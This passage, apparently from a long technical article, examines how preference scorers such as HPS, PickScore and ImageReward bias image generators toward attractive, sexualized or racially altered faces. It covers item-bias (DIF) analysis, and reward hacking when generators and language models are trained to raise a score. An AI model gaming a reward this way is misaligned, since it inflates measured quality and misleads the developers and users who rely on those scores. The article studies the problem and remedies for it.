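| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |

Attractiveness was not among the five strongest correlates of scores from CLIP or the LAION aesthetic predictor. PickScore and HPSv2.1 are versions of CLIP retrained on people's choices, and that training probably caused their bias about attractiveness.

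Instruction wording may explain ImageReward's lower figure. Its annotators considered prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness, while Pick-a-Pic's were told to click the image "you personally prefer". But the gap could also come from differences in the datasets' images and annotators, or in the scorers' base networks.

An edit that makes a face more attractive may also smooth the skin, change the apparent age or alter the image quality. Mannering and colleagues therefore also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, whose training data include real photographs. Its scores correlated at 0.35 with people's attractiveness labels on each of two datasets. The labels account for about 12% of the variation in scores, and flattering light could explain some of the correlation.

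The bias also depends on the caption. Replacing "a photo of a face" with a detailed description of each image generally weakened the correlation between scores and attractiveness edits, and removed it for ImageReward. The team also generated faces with five current and older generators and scored them against the prompts that produced them. The correlations between predicted attractiveness and score then ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. These correlations are a better guide to a typical evaluation than the 0.68 from the editing experiment.

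### Correcting the scores

Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove the bias after scoring, with a simple correction:

adjusted score = score + a × predicted attractiveness + b

A separate network predicts attractiveness. The fitting procedure chooses a and b so that the adjusted scores carry as little information as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the originals. For each generator, the team fitted a and b on 1,000 images and tested them on another 9,000. For HPSv3 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 combinations of four scorers and five generators, the highest correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.11.

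A developer comparing two models needs to change the correction so that both use the same a and b. When each model gets its own fit, the constant b keeps that model's average score close to the original, because the fitting keeps adjusted scores close to the originals. Separate fits therefore reduce the bias among each model's images but leave the gap between the two averages almost unchanged. If a is −2, and the average predicted attractiveness is 0.5 for the base model and 0.7 for the fine-tuned model, a shared correction takes 0.4 points off the fine-tuned model's lead.

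Even a shared correction can remove real improvements in quality along with the bias. A generator that stops drawing misshapen eyes will also draw more attractive faces, so part of the 0.4 points may be such an improvement. The lower correlations don't show that the adjusted scores agree better with people's judgments of quality.

### Prompts that ask for something unattractive

The bias conflicts with prompt consistency when the user wants an unattractive face. Mannering and colleagues tested this with ReNO, a method that adjusts the starting noise to raise a scorer's rating of the image without changing the generator's weights. They used HPSv2.1 as the scorer and "a photo of an unattractive face" as the prompt. For the generator PixArt-α, the average HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, but predicted attractiveness also rose, from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the images no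 longer showed what the prompt asked for.

In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that this problem is general, because the two senses of alignment conflict whenever someone asks for a picture that most people would dislike. An artist may want blur, clashing colours or a frightening face, but a scorer trained on average taste favours a picture the artist didn't ask for. They add that HPSv3's developers trained it only on pairs with very high agreement between annotators, which discards the pairs on which tastes differ.

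For their main test, they had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to request unconventional images, such as ones with poor lighting or little detail. A generator drew one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. Each scorer then rated both pictures against the rewritten caption. A large multimodal judge, which agreed closely with human raters, decided which picture fitted the rewritten caption better.

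| Scorer | Picked the better-fitting picture |
|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.3% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| BLIP | 96.5% |

CLIP and BLIP, the networks from which several preference models started, did better than the preference models. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training introduced the bias, and that the preference models can understand these prompts. The results support this for HPSv3 and HPSv2.1, but much less for PickScore, which did about as well as GPT-5. The unconventional picture was the right answer in roughly nine out of ten pairs or more, so a scorer could also do well just by favouring unusual pictures.

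In a narrower test, Guo and colleagues changed only the emotion, editing pictures of happy people to make them look angry, fearful or sad. They then scored both versions against a prompt that described the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the correct picture higher for only 19% of the angry prompts, 32% of the fearful ones and 44% of the sad ones. BLIP did so for 96%, 79% and 95%.

HPSv3 also marked down real photographs with intentional flaws, such as motion blur or film grain. In a test of 2,928 pictures from photography sites, it scored a clean generated version an average of 5.9 points higher than the photograph, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, even though the prompt described the effect.

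Fine-tuning can pass this bias on to a generator. Guo and colleagues compared FLUX with the version that Xue and colleagues had trained on HPS-v2.1 and CLIP scores. They asked both models for faces showing particular emotions and used BLIP to measure how well each face matched the requested emotion. Fine-tuning raised the score for happy faces from 0.50 to 0.61 but lowered it for angry faces from 0.51 to 0.27. Evaluators would miss this loss if their test prompts rarely mentioned negative emotions.

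### Sexualized images and changes of race

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used ReNO to test how optimizing for several scorers changes pictures of people. Their prompts named a gender and sometimes a race, an object or an activity, such as riding a bike. A classifier labelled each image before and after optimization, and the team counted any image labelled above "neutral" as sexualized or otherwise unsafe for work.

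Optimizing for PickScore raised the rate of sexualized images by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones, averaged over three generators. The team gave each image a value of 0 or 1 and averaged the changes after optimization. The count includes every image that the classifier rated above neutral, even those in its "low" category, so many of the added images may be only mildly sexualized.

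A second experiment used prompts that didn't specify race or gender, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Abdel Magid and colleagues searched for starting noise that produced people of different races, then optimized from that noise. CLIP classified each result by comparing it with photographs of people who had reported their own race.

| Scorer used for optimization | Images of Black people reclassified as White |
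|---|---|
| HPS | 86.1% |
| ImageReward | 80.5% |
| CLIP | 32.8% |
| PickScore | 8.0% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.7% |
| Control reward based on fine detail | 10.4% |

The control used the same classifier, so classification errors alone can't explain the results for HPS and ImageReward. PickScore, which increased sexualized images the most, turned images of Black people into images of White people no more often than the control did. But it changed the race in 49% of images of Asian people, compared with 18% for the control. A developer therefore can't show that a scorer is unbiased by testing for one of these biases in one group. A prompt-consistency score wouldn't detect these changes, because a White doctor matches the prompt as well as a Black doctor.

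The direction of a bias can also depend on the prompt. With HPS and occupation prompts, 16% of images of women became images of men, and 13% changed the other way. When Mannering and colleagues used HPSv2.1 with prompts that asked only for a face, 61 faces changed from male to female and three changed from female to male.

ReNO shows how a scorer's gradient changes a picture, but not how much fine-tuning with the same scorer would change a generator's pictures. Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned two generators, one with HPSv2.1 and one with PickScore. Both generators then drew faces that were more attractive on average, and drew more young people and more women.

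### Differential item functioning

Exam designers face a similar problem when one group of pupils does better than another on a question. The higher-scoring group may know more about the subject, or the question may be unfair. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) defines differential item functioning (DIF) as a difference in performance on a question between groups of people with about the same relevant knowledge and skill. Testers usually match people by their total test scores, then compare the groups' results on that question.

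Suk and Han adapt the method to algorithms in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. Their version needs three variables: the algorithm's decision, a "fair" variable that may properly influence it, and a group variable such as race or gender. For an image scorer, the decision could be whether a picture scores higher than a fixed comparison picture, the fair variable could be the quality the scorer is meant to measure, and the group variable could be a trait of the person shown.

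Abdel Magid and colleagues' other data suit this analysis. They scored sets of pictures in which mainly the person's race or gender varied, and fitted the following equation for each scorer, dataset and prompt:

score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error

The pictures in a set have similar content and settings, so they are already matched. If the matching is good, β₁, β₂ and β₃ should be close to zero for a prompt that says nothing about race or gender. But occupation prompts produced large gender differences, and the scorers tended to favour men in jobs that mostly men do and women in jobs that mostly women do. HPS and ImageReward also ranked White people highest, even when the prompt described a "dishonest" person. The matching is imperfect because some pictures also differ in earrings, facial hair or background.

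The result of a DIF analysis can depend entirely on the matching variable. In an invented example, a scorer compares 200 attractive and 200 less attractive faces with the same fixed picture. An evaluator matches the faces first by fidelity, and then by whether people chose them over that picture.

| Matching variable | Level | Attractive faces that win | Less attractive faces that win |
|---|---|---|---|
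| Fidelity | Few defects | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fidelity | Visible defects | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Human choice | People chose the face | 120 of 160 | 60 of 80 |
| Human choice | People chose the comparison picture | 10 of 40 | 30 of 120 |

The Mantel–Haenszel method, a standard test for DIF, combines the levels into one odds ratio. At each level it multiplies the attractive faces' wins by the less attractive faces' losses, and the attractive faces' losses by the less attractive faces' wins. It divides each product by the number of faces at that level and adds up the results:

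odds ratio = (80 × 40 ÷ 200 + 50 × 70 ÷ 200) ÷ (20 × 60 ÷ 200 + 50 × 30 ÷ 200) = 33.5 ÷ 13.5 = 2.48

Testers convert this odds ratio to another scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35, which gives −2.1. NCES's *Categorization of Items According to DIF Criteria* (2008) sets out the rules for the main American survey of school achievement. This result falls in the strongest category, C, which requires a size above 1.5 that is also significantly greater than 1. When the evaluator analyzes the same scorer decisions but matches by human choice, attractive and less attractive faces win equally often at each level, 75% of the time when people chose the face and 25% when they didn't. The odds ratio is then 1 and the converted value is 0, which is category A, no DIF.

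A recent audit of language models had a similar result. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. When models were matched on a single overall score, the strict Mantel–Haenszel test flagged 13 of 398 questions. Only one flag remained when models were matched separately within three groups of questions that called for different kinds of response.

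A DIF flag doesn't prove that a question is unfair. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for item bias. Zieky gives the example of a breast cancer question that women find easier than equally knowledgeable men do. The question is fair in a licensing exam for nurses, who all need to know the answer, but might be unfair in a test of general knowledge.

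### Whether preference is the target

On one view, a preference scorer should predict what people choose, whatever their reasons. People like attractive faces, just as they often like vivid colour, so a scorer that ignored attractiveness would predict their choices less well. By this standard, the scorer in the invented example is working correctly. Guo and colleagues accept that reward models "do what they claimed", which is to find pleasing images, but they object to that goal.

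The opposing view is that a choice between two pictures matters mainly as a sign of quality or of how well a picture follows its prompt. Mannering and colleagues take this view when they propose that scores should depend on attractiveness only if the prompt explicitly asks for it. Their strongest evidence comes from the participants who ranked by fidelity. Attractiveness influenced their answers even though the question was about image quality.

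The choice between these positions depends on what the developer claims. A bias that users share makes the scorer more accurate at predicting whether people will pick the fine-tuned model's portraits more often. But if the developer claims that the model draws better or follows prompts more closely, the same bias is construct-irrelevant variance, and the scorer's agreement with people's choices can't rule it out because people share the bias.

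Researchers who claim only that people prefer a model's images still have to specify which people. Someone who types "an unattractive face" presumably wants one, whatever most annotators would pick. Guo and colleagues note that about 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40, so their average taste may not match that of a product's users. Some preferences are also poor targets even when a scorer predicts them correctly. If many Pick-a-Pic users chose sexualized pictures of women, a generator that draws more of them will please those users, but a company that sells the generator to schools would not call this an improvement. Messick's account of validity covers this case because it includes the consequences of using a score.

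The developer whose fine-tuned model won 350 of 500 prompts can start by separating the prompts that produce pictures of people from the rest. Suppose the model won 160 of 200 prompts with people (80%) and 190 of the other 300 (63%). Attractive faces could explain some of the wins in the first group, but not in the second. For the first group, the developer can ask raters to count defects and check whether the picture matches each part of the prompt, without asking which picture they like better.

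## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score

Researchers usually measure a scorer's agreement rate on images that were not optimized for that scorer. Fine-tuning a model on the scorer changes the images it generates, and the scorer overrates many of the new ones.

Selecting images by score is enough to raise scores more than quality. In a simplified example, each score is the sum of an image's quality and the scorer's error, and the two vary independently across the base model's images, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The scorer then picks the better image in 75% of random pairs, about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on Hu and colleagues' benchmark. Images that score 2 points above average are, on average, 1 point better in quality, and the other point is error.

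Unlike selection, training can produce images that the base model would almost never draw, and nobody has measured how well the scorer agrees with people on those images. The score can also keep rising after the images have stopped improving. Once an image shows everything in the prompt, it can't match the prompt any better, but the generator can still make the colours stronger, which the scorer may wrongly reward.

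### Curves from language models

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They couldn't ask people about every output, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against one of these smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the outputs.

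They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of how much more probable the new model makes its own outputs than the old one did. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

picking the best of n answers: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

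The starting model's gold score is zero, and α and β depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall, while the score used for training keeps rising for much longer. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at ln d = α ÷ β − 1. With invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = e² ≈ 7.4, where the gold score is 7.4 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 1.48. By d = e³ ≈ 20, the gold score has fallen back to zero.

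Larger reward models gave higher peaks in the gold score. A penalty on the KL divergence didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, so in these experiments it acted much like stopping training early. In 2024, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall for DPO and related methods, which train no separate reward model. Sometimes the decline began before the first pass through the data ended.

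### A generator that ignored its prompts

The appendix to *PRDP* (2024) shows the same divergence in images. It compares PRDP, a reinforcement-learning method with a KL penalty, to DDPO, which has none. Both methods trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 45 animal names, with the LAION aesthetic predictor as the only reward. HPSv2 and PickScore were not used in training. The table gives averages over 64 images for each of the same 45 prompts.

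| Model | Aesthetic predictor (trained on) | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| DDPO | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |
| PRDP, penalty weight 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
| PRDP, penalty weight 1 | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| PRDP, penalty weight 10 | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |

DDPO raised the aesthetic score almost to the top of its 10-point scale, but the model drew similar pictures regardless of which animal the prompt named. The aesthetic predictor could not detect this failure because it never receives the prompt. If PickScore's scores are multiplied by 100, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a person would choose the DDPO image over the base model's only 16% of the time.

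A strong penalty reduced the aesthetic gain by about half and kept both held-out scores, PickScore and HPSv2, at or above the base model's values. With a penalty weight of 1, PickScore was above the base model's value and HPSv2 was below it. A paper that reported only PickScore could call this model an improvement, while one that reported only HPSv2 could call it a case of reward hacking.

### Four rewards and the same distorted objects

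The aesthetic predictor is an easy target. Yunqi Hong and colleagues tested stronger rewards in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026). They trained Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates images, in versions with one billion and seven billion parameters. Each version went through about 3,000 training steps under each of four rewards:

- HPS, a preference model.
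- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects.
- ORM, a multimodal model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

The gains were mostly limited to scorers in the same family as the reward. Training the smaller model on the detector or ORM raised that reward but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and the image-quality score DeQA. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered both measures of prompt consistency, and after about 1,200 steps the scores began to collapse. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. The combined reward gave steadier but smaller gains.

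The pictures changed in ways that fit the rewards. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated scenes, while training on the detector or ORM produced plain scenes centred on the requested objects. Under all four rewards, Hong and colleagues found distorted objects, such as impossible tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To find out why training didn't remove these distortions, they assembled 202 pairs of images, each with a clean image and a distorted one for the same prompt. A tie counts as half in the last column.

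| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Distorted image higher | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |

With 202 pairs, the margin of error for a scorer without ties is about 7 points. HPS is therefore indistinguishable from guessing, and the aesthetic predictor chose the distorted image more often than chance would explain. The detector and ORM each gave both images the same score on more than 70% of pairs, though they were right about three quarters of the time when the scores differed. Reinforcement learning works from differences in reward, so a tie does not train the model to avoid the distorted image.

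The evidence that training made the images worse is weaker. On EvalAlign, an automated measure of how faithfully images depict things, the smaller base model scored 0.764 and the four trained models scored between 0.756 and 0.784. This suggests that training left the distortions in place rather than adding many new ones. On the WISE benchmark, GPT-4o rated the smaller model's images as more realistic after training on any of the four rewards, with scores rising from 0.36 to between 0.41 and 0.48. Only the larger model's scores support a real decline. Training on HPS lowered its realism score from 0.547 to 0.475 and its overall score from 0.469 to 0.451. Hong and colleagues collected no human ratings of the trained models, so these conflicts between automated judges remain unresolved.

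### Whether a held-out scorer is an independent check

Many papers guard against reward hacking by also reporting scores from scorers not used in training. The value of this check depends on how independent those scorers are from the reward, and popular scorers have a lot in common.

| Scorer | Network it started from | Human judgments it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | None |
| Aesthetic predictor | CLIP | Ratings of images without prompts |
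| PickScore | CLIP | Pick-a-Pic choices |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | HPDv2 choices |
| ImageReward | BLIP | Its own ranked images |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | HPDv3 choices |
| VQAScore | A question-answering model | None |

If a generator learns to exploit something CLIP gets wrong, four of these scores may rise together. Scorers with different networks can still be linked. HPSv3 uses a different network from HPSv2, but their papers share three authors, and the two teams may have given annotators similar instructions. A scorer can also share training data with the generator, as when PickScore, which was trained on Pick-a-Pic, scores a generator trained on the same dataset.

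The conclusion can depend on the choice of held-out scorer. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval without a KL penalty. These are some of the scores before and after training.

| Measure | Base model | After training on GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| CLIPScore | 28.2 | 28.4 |
| PickScore | 22.40 | 21.92 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.73 |
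| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 6.73 |

The HPSv3 score suggests a severe loss of quality, and the noise and blurred backgrounds in the example pictures support this. A developer who reported only GenEval and CLIPScore would appear to have succeeded. Reward hacking can, however, occur in the same training run as real improvement. If the automated count is right, the training also improved the model's counting. In a separate counting experiment, the same method raised accuracy on prompts for ten objects from 1% to 28%, even though the training prompts specified at most nine.

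A scorer can also lose its independence when developers use it for something other than the reward. In the GARDO paper, He and colleagues list the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward among their "unseen" measures, but GARDO uses both during training to decide which images to penalize. Both therefore influence the result, although neither supplies the reward. A developer who saves 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best PickScore has likewise optimized for PickScore, even if training never used it.

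### When public scorers rise and GPT-4's ratings fall

The clearest sign of a shared bias comes from inpainting, in which a generator fills in a masked part of an image. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, with DPO. For each prompt, they generated 16 candidates and used a scorer to pick the best and worst as a training pair. They did this with each of nine scorers and with an ensemble that averaged their rankings, then rated every resulting model with the same nine scorers and GPT-4.

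On BrushNet, HPSv2 and GPT-4 disagreed about which training had worked. The table gives scores on BrushBench, one of the two benchmarks.

| Scorer used to build the training pairs | HPSv2 score | GPT-4 rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.51 | 79.4 |
| HPSv2 | 27.82 | 79.9 |
| PickScore | 27.32 | 82.7 |

By HPSv2's scores, training on PickScore made BrushNet worse than no training at all. GPT-4 gave that model its highest rating of the twelve.

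Shen and colleagues then increased the amount of training data. When they used HPSv2 to choose the pairs, scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor all improved with the extra data, but GPT-4's ratings fell markedly in the later stages. Three of those four scorers were held out, and none of the three showed the decline. They suspect that the four scorers share a bias.

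This conclusion depends on GPT-4 being the better judge. On 500 pairs of inpainted images, it agreed with volunteers 86% of the time, compared with 82% for HPSv2 and 80% for PickScore. That advantage is small, and GPT-4's agreement with volunteers may also have fallen as the image model was trained.

In a 2026 extension, *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in 1,000 pairs from each scorer's training data. GPT-4 rated every image for brightness, composition and colour. In HPSv2's data, the winning images scored 1.4, 3.6 and 4.1 points higher than the losing ones. In PickScore's data, the differences were 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2. HPSv2 could therefore have learned to favour bright, busy and colourful images from its annotators' choices. Yuan and colleagues say that PickScore has the opposite bias, but its training data show almost no preference in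 either direction.

The result was different for FLUX.1 Fill, where GPT-4 gave the version trained on HPSv2 its highest rating on both benchmarks. Shen and colleagues note that BrushNet already produces vivid pictures, while FLUX.1 Fill produces plain ones. More colour could therefore improve FLUX.1 Fill's pictures and spoil BrushNet's, as the inverted U in de Ridder's experiments would predict.

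### A small Campbell–Fiske matrix

Shen and colleagues' results can also be used for Campbell and Fiske's check for shared method variance, in which scores reflect the method more than the quality being measured. They tested twelve versions of BrushNet: the base model, one trained on random pairs, nine trained with single scorers and one trained with the ensemble. The matrix shows the correlations between scorers across these versions, calculated from the published BrushBench scores. CLIPScore and VQAScore are meant to measure prompt consistency. HPSv2 and GPT-4 are used as measures of preference, although 30 of GPT-4's 100 points are for matching the prompt.

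| | CLIPScore | HPSv2 | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 (CLIP, preference) | 0.85 | | |
| VQAScore (other network, prompt consistency) | −0.07 | 0.09 | |
| GPT-4 (other network, preference) | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.25 |

The scores do not seem to mainly reflect the qualities they are named after. The two measures of prompt consistency are almost uncorrelated (−0.07), as are the two measures of preference (−0.02). The highest correlation, 0.85, is between two CLIP-based scorers that are supposed to measure different things.

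The correlations in the matrix are not robust, however. VQAScore hardly varied between versions, so noise alone could explain its low correlations. With only twelve versions, the 95% interval around the correlation of −0.02 runs from about −0.6 to +0.6. Leaving out the version trained on PickScore raises the correlation between HPSv2 and GPT-4 to 0.56, although the correlation between HPSv2 and CLIPScore is still higher, at 0.79. On FLUX.1 Fill, HPSv2 and GPT-4 correlate at 0.87 across the same twelve kinds of training.

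PickScore gives very different results from HPSv2. It is also a retrained CLIP, but across the BrushNet versions it correlates at 0.98 with GPT-4 and only 0.12 with CLIPScore. A shared network is therefore a reason to suspect shared errors, but not proof of them. Developers who have trained several versions of a model can calculate these correlations for their own scorers, preferably using human ratings instead of GPT-4's.

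### Loss of diversity

A generator can also lose variety even when the scorer makes no mistakes. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) prove that if training only maximizes the average reward, the optimal solution is to generate the single highest-scoring image every time. Suppose a prompt has three possible images, scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Generating each equally often gives an average of 0.8, while always generating the first gives 0.9.

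The proof assumes that the generator can learn any distribution of images and that no two images tie for the highest score. Real training falls short of this ideal but moves toward it. Jena and colleagues call the collapse reward hacking and attribute it to the objective rather than to flaws in the reward. A more accurate scorer would therefore reduce errors in quality but would not stop the collapse.

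He and colleagues used a vision model to turn each image for a prompt into a vector, then measured diversity as the average of one minus the cosine similarity over all pairs. If three images have cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with one another, their diversity is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.2. Training on GenEval without a penalty lowered diversity from 21.84 to 15.6 on the paper's scale, a fall of 29%. Training on text rendering lowered it to 18.15.

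A test with one image per prompt can't detect a loss of variety. Suppose each image from the base model has a 60% chance of suiting a user, independently of the others. The fine-tuned model has a 75% chance, but all its images for a prompt look alike, so either all of them suit the user or none do. The fine-tuned model does better when each user makes one image. If users make four and keep the best, the base model satisfies 1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 97% of them, and the fine-tuned model still satisfies 75%.

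The developer in the invented example can check for this by generating eight images per prompt from each model and comparing the average distance between images for the same prompt. The developer should count only images that match the prompt, since a model that ignores the prompt half the time will also produce varied images.

### Penalties for leaving the base model

The most common remedy is a penalty for leaving the base model, as in Flow-GRPO. He and colleagues set out what the penalty does in the ideal case. For any two images,

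ratio of their probabilities after training = ratio under the base model × e^(difference in reward ÷ β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the base model draws two images equally often, but the scorer rates the first 0.2 points higher by mistake. With β = 0.1, training makes the first image e² ≈ 7 times as likely as the second. With β = 0.02, it makes it e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as likely. The penalty doesn't correct the scorer's error, but it limits how much the error affects the generator.

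The penalty limits real improvements in the same way. In He and colleagues' experiments, a light penalty kept HPSv3 at 10.17 and diversity at 21.73, close to or above the base model's values, but GenEval reached only 0.81 instead of 0.95 after the same number of steps. That version also omitted GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step that magnifies small differences. Omitting the division without adding a penalty helped much less, and HPSv3 ended at 6.91.

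The right weight also varies between generators. Jena and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave its best images at a weight of 0.1 and broke down at 10, where SDXL did well. Finding the right weight took a separate 32 GPU-hour training run for each setting.

GARDO applies the penalty only to the images with the largest gap between their training reward and their other scores, about 10% of the total. To calculate the gap, it takes the share of the batch that an image beats on the training reward and subtracts the average share it beats on two other scorers. An image that beats 90% of the batch on text rendering but 20% and 30% on the other two has a gap of 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. The method also updates the reference model during training and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

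With all of these changes, GenEval reached 0.95 and diversity rose to 24.95. HPSv3 rose from 6.73 to 9.27, recovering most, but not all, of the drop from the base model's 9.70.

Jena and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no retraining. Early denoising steps decide an image's overall composition, and later ones fill in the details. Their method mixes the two models' predictions at each step:

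prediction used = γ × (base model's prediction) + (1 − γ) × (fine-tuned model's prediction)

The weight γ falls from 1 to 0 as the image is generated, so the base model supplies varied compositions and the fine-tuned model finishes them. In the paper's tests, this kept more diversity at a given reward than either a KL penalty or scaling down the fine-tuned weights. A developer who uses the method has to evaluate the mixture, because its scores will differ from those of the fine-tuned model alone.

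### Combining rewards

If scorers make different mistakes, averaging them should cancel some of the error. Shen and colleagues report that their ensemble came first or second in 11 of 12 comparisons on BrushNet and 7 of 12 on FLUX.1 Fill. But those comparisons used scorers that belonged to the ensemble, so training had optimized for all of them.

GPT-4's ratings are a fairer test, and they placed the ensemble second in three of four comparisons and sixth in the other. PickScore alone did better in every comparison on BrushNet, as did HPSv2 alone on FLUX.1 Fill. The ensemble's advantage is that a developer doesn't have to know in advance which scorer suits the generator. Yuan and colleagues later found that models trained with this ensemble still showed reward hacking, and proposed a version that calibrates the scorers against one another.

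Averaging the scores of several reward models can't remove an error that all of them make. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found this in language models in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), where ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. Hong and colleagues' combined reward failed in the same way. HPS didn't distinguish clean images from distorted ones, and the detector usually gave both the same score, so the sum of the two barely penalized distortions.

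A scorer that targets the missing quality can help more. Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward by asking a multimodal model whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and using the probability of "no" as the score. An automatic procedure rewrote the question until the answers matched about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward chose the clean image in 80% of the 202 pairs. This figure may be too high because the paper doesn't describe a separate set of images for tuning.

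Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised GPT-4o's realism rating of the larger model from 0.475 to 0.661, above the base model's 0.547. The aesthetic rating fell from 0.653 to 0.582, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

### Flatter gradients

Methods that follow the reward's gradient have a further weakness. A neural network's output can change sharply when an image changes in ways that people can't see. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to the adversarial attacks that exploit this weakness in image classifiers. They define the sharpness of a reward as

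sharpness = score of the image − lowest score among nearly identical images

If an image scores 0.30 but a tiny change can lower its score to 0.22, its sharpness is 0.08. Another image might score 0.28 and never drop below 0.27 under equally small changes. Ordinary training favours the first image, but training on the lowest nearby score favours the second. Kim and Sim estimate that lowest score by moving the image one small step in the direction that reduces its score fastest. They also make a similar small change to the generator's weights.

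One paper reports that when Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on HPSv2, sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. The paper presents this as a link between sharpness and human preference, but PickScore and ImageReward are both automated scorers. The correlations were also measured over the course of training, so if sharpness rises while PickScore falls, the two will correlate even if neither affects the other.

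The comparison of trained models is stronger evidence. On the HPD prompts, AlignProp, a gradient method, raised HPSv2.1 from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With flattened rewards, it reached 32.02 on HPSv2.1 and 21.53 on PickScore. Gains for the other methods were smaller. Kim and Sim also ran a study with 17 raters, which they describe as too small for firm conclusions.

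### Gold scores made from other scorers

Developers who want to stop training before quality declines need to watch something besides the reward. *GRPO-Guard* uses a "gold score" that combines HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. GRPO has a safeguard that should ignore an update once an image's probability has risen too far, but in flow-matching models a bias in the calculation prevented this upper limit from ever taking effect. *GRPO-Guard* corrects the bias, which gave higher gold scores than ordinary Flow-GRPO. A standard KL penalty slowed training considerably.

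The "gold" score in *GRPO-Guard* is weaker evidence than the one in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments. Their gold model had labelled all the training data, so it defined the truth within the experiment, and a fall in its score was by definition a failure. The gold score in *GRPO-Guard* is a composite of three imperfect scorers, two of which barely beat guessing on Hu and colleagues' recent images. A fall in the composite is a good reason to stop training and look at the images, but quality may be falling even while the composite rises, as GPT-4's ratings suggested for BrushNet.

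## Fine-tuned models judged by both people and scorers

In several papers, both people and scorers rated the same fine-tuned models. In the early papers, they mostly agreed that fine-tuning helped. In two papers from 2025, people often gave worse ratings to the models that the scorers rated higher.

### Three rewards for one generator

Xu and colleagues used their ReFL method to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 once each with HPS (the predecessor of HPSv2), PickScore and ImageReward as the reward. Annotators ranked the models' images for each prompt. Some prompts came from real users, and others from a "multi-task" benchmark of deliberately difficult requests. The predicted win rate in the table is calculated by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to each model's gain in ImageReward score over the base model.

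| Prompts | Reward used in training | ImageReward score | Predicted win rate against base | Human win rate against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | None (base model) | 0.1058 | | |
| Real users | HPS | 0.4749 | 59.1% | 52.9% |
| Real users | PickScore | 0.4618 | 58.8% | 56.9% |
| Real users | ImageReward | 0.6072 | 62.3% | 58.4% |
| Multi-task | None (base model) | 0.1859 | | |
| Multi-task | HPS | 0.4646 | 56.9% | 52.9% |
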